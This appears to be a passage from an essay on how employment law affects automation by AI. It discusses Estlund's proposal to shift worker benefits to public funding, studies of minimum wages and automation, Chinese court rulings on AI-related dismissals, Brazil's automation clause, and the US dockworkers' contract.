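In *What Should We Do After Work?* (2018), Cynthia Estlund, who teaches labour law at New York University, argues that employment law as a whole acts as a tax on hiring people, though she supports most of the duties it imposes. Besides wages and benefits, she counts the risk of lawsuits, strikes and employees' mistakes, none of which appear in the statistics above. She quotes a banker who said company heads now ask, "Can I automate it? If not, can I outsource it?" She also writes that payroll taxes and compulsory insurance can add 18 to 26 percent to a salary, about twice the Bureau's average for full-time workers.

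Employers can escape these costs by using outside contractors, which labour scholars call fissuring. Many of those scholars want to make large firms responsible for their contractors' workers too. Estlund thinks this is sensible but creates a dilemma, because firms can also escape the costs of employing people by automating, which she calls "the ultimate exit". If a court rules that Uber employs its drivers, Uber has to pay for their legal protection, which gives it more reason to buy self-driving cars.

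Estlund proposes deciding what workers should have separately from who should pay for it. Employers would keep the duties that only they can carry out, such as preventing injuries and discrimination and giving people their jobs back after family leave. The public would pay for health insurance and for income during that leave, through taxes on high incomes, wealth, consumption or financial transactions. Estlund would also combine a moderate minimum wage with tax credits or wage subsidies for low-paid workers, and would keep each existing benefit until its replacement was ready.

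In the example, if the public paid for the clerk's insurance and wages stayed the same, the shop's cost per question would fall from $4.71 to $4.31, counting payroll tax. The shop would then have no reason to buy a program that cost $4.50 a question. It would still buy the 40-cent program, but the clerk would stay insured after losing the job. Estlund expects the whole reform to slow automation only modestly, and mostly where firms automate to save on labour rather than to improve quality or reliability.

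Some advocates for workers object that employers ought to pay what their workers need. In 1937, the US Supreme Court described public support for underpaid workers as a subsidy for "unconscionable employers". Estlund sympathises but thinks the principle defeats itself once employers can avoid this duty by automating. Another objection is that high standards push firms towards more productive methods and better jobs, as some supporters of the first minimum wage laws hoped. Estlund replies that this works only if new jobs appear as fast as old ones disappear, which is uncertain with AI.

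### Whether higher labour costs speed up automation

Estlund's argument depends on how strongly employers respond to labour costs. Norwegian firms responded clearly to higher payroll taxes, but minimum wage rises seem to have weaker effects.

In *People Versus Machines* (2018), Grace Lordan and David Neumark used US survey data from 1980 to 2015 and found that a $1 rise in the minimum wage lowered the share of low-skilled workers in easily automated jobs by about 0.4 percentage points. Some of these workers ended up with worse jobs or none, and older factory workers were among the hardest hit. Daniel Aaronson and Brian Phelan (2019) found that minimum wage rises reduced employment in routine mental work, such as a cashier's, but that growth in other low-wage jobs offset those losses in the short run.

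Orley Ashenfelter and Štěpán Jurajda studied one technology, the touch screens on which McDonald's customers order. They collected wages and prices from almost every US restaurant in the chain between 2016 and 2020. Restaurants where the minimum wage rose passed nearly all of the extra cost on to customers. They did not install the screens any faster, probably in part because the company was putting them in across the country regardless of local wages.

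Higher wages may matter more for what engineers invent. Antoine Dechezleprêtre, David Hémous, Morten Olsen and Carlo Zanella linked machinery patents to wages in the countries where each firm sells. When low-skilled wages in those markets were 1 percent higher, firms produced at least 2 percent more automation inventions, while higher wages for skilled workers tended to reduce that number. Labour costs therefore affect which technologies are developed as well as how quickly, and firms in low-wage countries can later buy the machines too.

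The falling price of AI programs is likely to matter much more than wages. Suppose a program now costs more than a clerk, but its price halves every year. A 10 percent rise in the clerk's pay would make the program the cheaper option only about seven weeks sooner.

### What a machine does not need

Defenders of employment law can reply that it exists to protect workers, and that a machine has no interests to protect. A program cannot be overworked, injured or cheated of its wages. On this view, asking for equal treatment makes no sense, and Craig says something close to this about legal neutrality in general. Estlund accepts much of the argument, noting that automation removes some of the harms the law tries to prevent. Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones in China, faced a scandal over workers' suicides in 2010 and had replaced 60,000 workers with robots by 2016. Some of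 the jobs it automated were dangerous.

The reply is stronger for some duties than for others. If a robot takes over a miner's job, the miner no longer risks injury at work. A safety law that raises the cost of employing miners therefore makes the employer account for a real cost of using people, much as strict liability makes a carmaker account for the cost of crashes. But if a program takes over a clerk's job, the clerk can still get ill and still needs health insurance. Requiring employers to pay for that insurance makes replacing the clerk look cheaper than it is for society.

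| What the worker needs | Does the need disappear if a machine takes the job? | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from injury at work | Yes | Employer |
| Limits on working hours | Yes | Employer |
| Protection from discrimination at work | Yes | Employer |
| Health insurance | No | Public |
| Income during family leave | No | Public |
| Enough income to live on | No | Both |

The last column gives Estlund's answers, though Estlund's test is whether the employer causes the problem or can prevent it. Both tests give the same answer in every row, so moving the insurance costs would make the choice between a clerk and a program more neutral without weakening any protection.

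### The Chinese rulings on replacement by AI

US employment law raises the cost of human work but does not try to stop employers from replacing people. Chinese courts have gone further. China's Labour Contract Law lets a firm dismiss a worker with ordinary severance, about a month's pay for each year of service, if a major change in "objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides cannot agree on a new one. A worker dismissed unlawfully can claim twice as much. Several firms have argued that the arrival of AI was a major change of this kind.

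In the Beijing case, a man had collected map data by hand since July 2009. His employer switched to automated collection in early 2024, closed his department and dismissed him late that year. An arbitration panel ruled in his favour and two courts upheld its decision, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). They reasoned that the change cited to justify such a dismissal must be something a firm cannot foresee or control, such as a natural disaster, whereas adopting AI is a business decision. The firm also failed to show that it had tried to agree on another job with him. The city's labour bureau published the case as a model on December 26, 2025.

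In the Hangzhou case, a worker surnamed Zhou joined a technology company in November 2022 to check the output of AI models, which later took over most of that work. eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that the company offered him another job at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and dismissed him when he refused. The company offered him 311,695 yuan (about $45,000) in compensation, but he wanted more and went to arbitration. The arbitrators and then the Yuhang District Court found the dismissal unlawful. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court agreed and published its ruling on April 28, 2026. China Daily reports that the company had to pay more than 260,000 yuan. This was probably on top of its offer, since the arbitrators had backed Zhou's claim for additional compensation.

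A court in Guangzhou published a similar ruling in June. A graphic designer had received 41,000 yuan when AI replaced him, and the court awarded him another 35,000 yuan (about $5,200), according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026).

These rulings protect people with employment contracts but do little for job applicants or the more than 200 million people in China's gig economy. Firms can also lawfully replace staff by negotiating a departure, offering a reasonable alternative job, or using a separate article of the law that allows large layoffs after "major technological innovation". That article covers layoffs of at least 20 people or a tenth of the workforce, and the firm must first consult staff and try to change their contracts. A firm may therefore have a better legal case for replacing 20 clerks at once than for replacing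 one.

Under China's rules, the $40,000 clerk would be owed $10,000 in ordinary severance after three years in the job, or $20,000 if the dismissal were unlawful. An employer would recover the $20,000 in under seven months with the 40-cent program, which saves $36,000 a year, but would need ten years with the $3.80 program, which saves only $2,000 a year. The rule therefore works like a one-off automation tax paid to the displaced worker, and it mainly discourages so-so automation.

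Nobody has yet measured whether the rulings affect how many people Chinese firms replace. Zhou's lawyer says in The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026) that workers have become far more willing to sue. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told NPR that the state has neither the capacity nor the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. Zhou won money, but he is 35, and many Chinese technology firms consider people that age too old to hire.

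Like a layoff tax, the rulings may hurt people looking for work. When German factories installed robots between 1994 and 2014, existing workers mostly stayed at the same firm, and the fall in factory jobs came entirely from firms hiring fewer young people, according to Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021). In June 2026, nearly one in six Chinese people aged 16 to 24 could not find a job.

In October 2026, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued guidelines that cover more than dismissals. Under the guidelines, officials should assess the risk to jobs before approving AI projects with a large impact, and employers should give affected workers advance notice (Zhang and Fan, 2026, *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*). AI should also go first to industries that are dangerous or short of workers, while officials manage its pace in industries that employ many people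 (Yicai Global, 2026, *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*). If officials follow them, the guidelines could slow automation more than the court rulings do, but the government is also pushing firms to adopt AI quickly.

### Brazil's unfulfilled promise

Brazil's 1988 constitution gives urban and rural workers a right to "protection in the face of automation", to be set out in a law that Congress never passed. The country's chief prosecutor took the matter to the Supreme Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal), which ruled unanimously in *ADO 73* on October 9, 2025 that this failure was unconstitutional. The court gave Congress 24 months to act.

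The clause formally protects everyone, but for now it has no practical effect, so firms have nothing to avoid. It also does not specify whether protection means limits on machines, compensation or retraining. The Brazilian article *Negociação coletiva como resposta à omissão do Congresso* considers whether unions and employers could fill the gap through collective bargaining.

Brazil does have a narrower law, in force since 2000, that bans self-service petrol pumps and so keeps hundreds of thousands of attendants in work. Self-service mostly moves the attendant's work to the customer, as self-checkout does, so the ban probably costs drivers less than banning a highly productive machine would.

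### The dockworkers' contract

A union contract limits automation at ports on the US East and Gulf Coasts. The International Longshoremen's Association went on strike for three days in October 2024, and its members approved a six-year agreement in February 2025. Base pay will rise from $39 to $63 an hour. The contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment that works without people. Employers may bring in semi-automated cranes if they and the union agree on staffing, and The Wall Street Journal reported that employers must add a worker for each additional crane.

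At $63 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, that worker would cost $126,000 in base pay. The staffing rule works like a yearly tax of that amount on each crane, except that a dockworker receives the money. An employer would still buy a crane that saved more than $126,000 a year. Without the staffing rule and the ban, the 62 percent pay rise would itself give employers a strong reason to automate.

The contract protects union members in the ports it covers, but not truck drivers or warehouse workers. Software is harder to police than cranes. In June 2024, the union broke off talks over a system at the port of Mobile, Alabama, that let trucks through the gate without a union worker. Shippers can also send cargo through other ports, and employers can press for looser terms when the contract expires in 2030.

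It is too early to know how the contract has affected trade or jobs. The ban may cost less than it seems, because automated ports have often disappointed their owners. A McKinsey survey in 2018 found that automation cut ports' operating costs by 15 to 35 percent but lowered productivity by 7 to 15 percent. If fully automated terminals are so-so technology, the dockworkers gain more from the ban than everyone else loses. The cost of the ban will rise if the technology improves greatly before 2030.

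### Neutrality and job protection

The Chinese rulings come closest to passing a neutrality test, because the courts refused to treat AI as a special excuse. A firm that dismissed Zhou to hire someone cheaper would almost certainly have lost too, since saving money is a business decision whether a person or an AI takes over the work. The firm could still cancel a program without paying severance, but severance compensates people for a loss that a program doesn't suffer.

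China's new guidelines, the Brazilian clause and the petrol pump law all single out machines or self-service, so they fail the test. The dockworkers' contract would also fail if it were a statute, but Abbott's principle applies only to law. A union and an employer may agree to whatever terms suit them, although the importers and shoppers who pay for the deal had no say in it.

A rule that fails the test is hardest to justify when it blocks a machine outright even though money could have protected the workers. In 1960, the West Coast dockworkers' union let employers mechanise in return for about $29 million, paid into a fund that guaranteed existing members' earnings and let older ones retire early. The dockworkers got this deal because they could close the ports. Clerks scattered across thousands of shops have no such power, so severance pay set by law may be the closest they can get to a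 similar deal.
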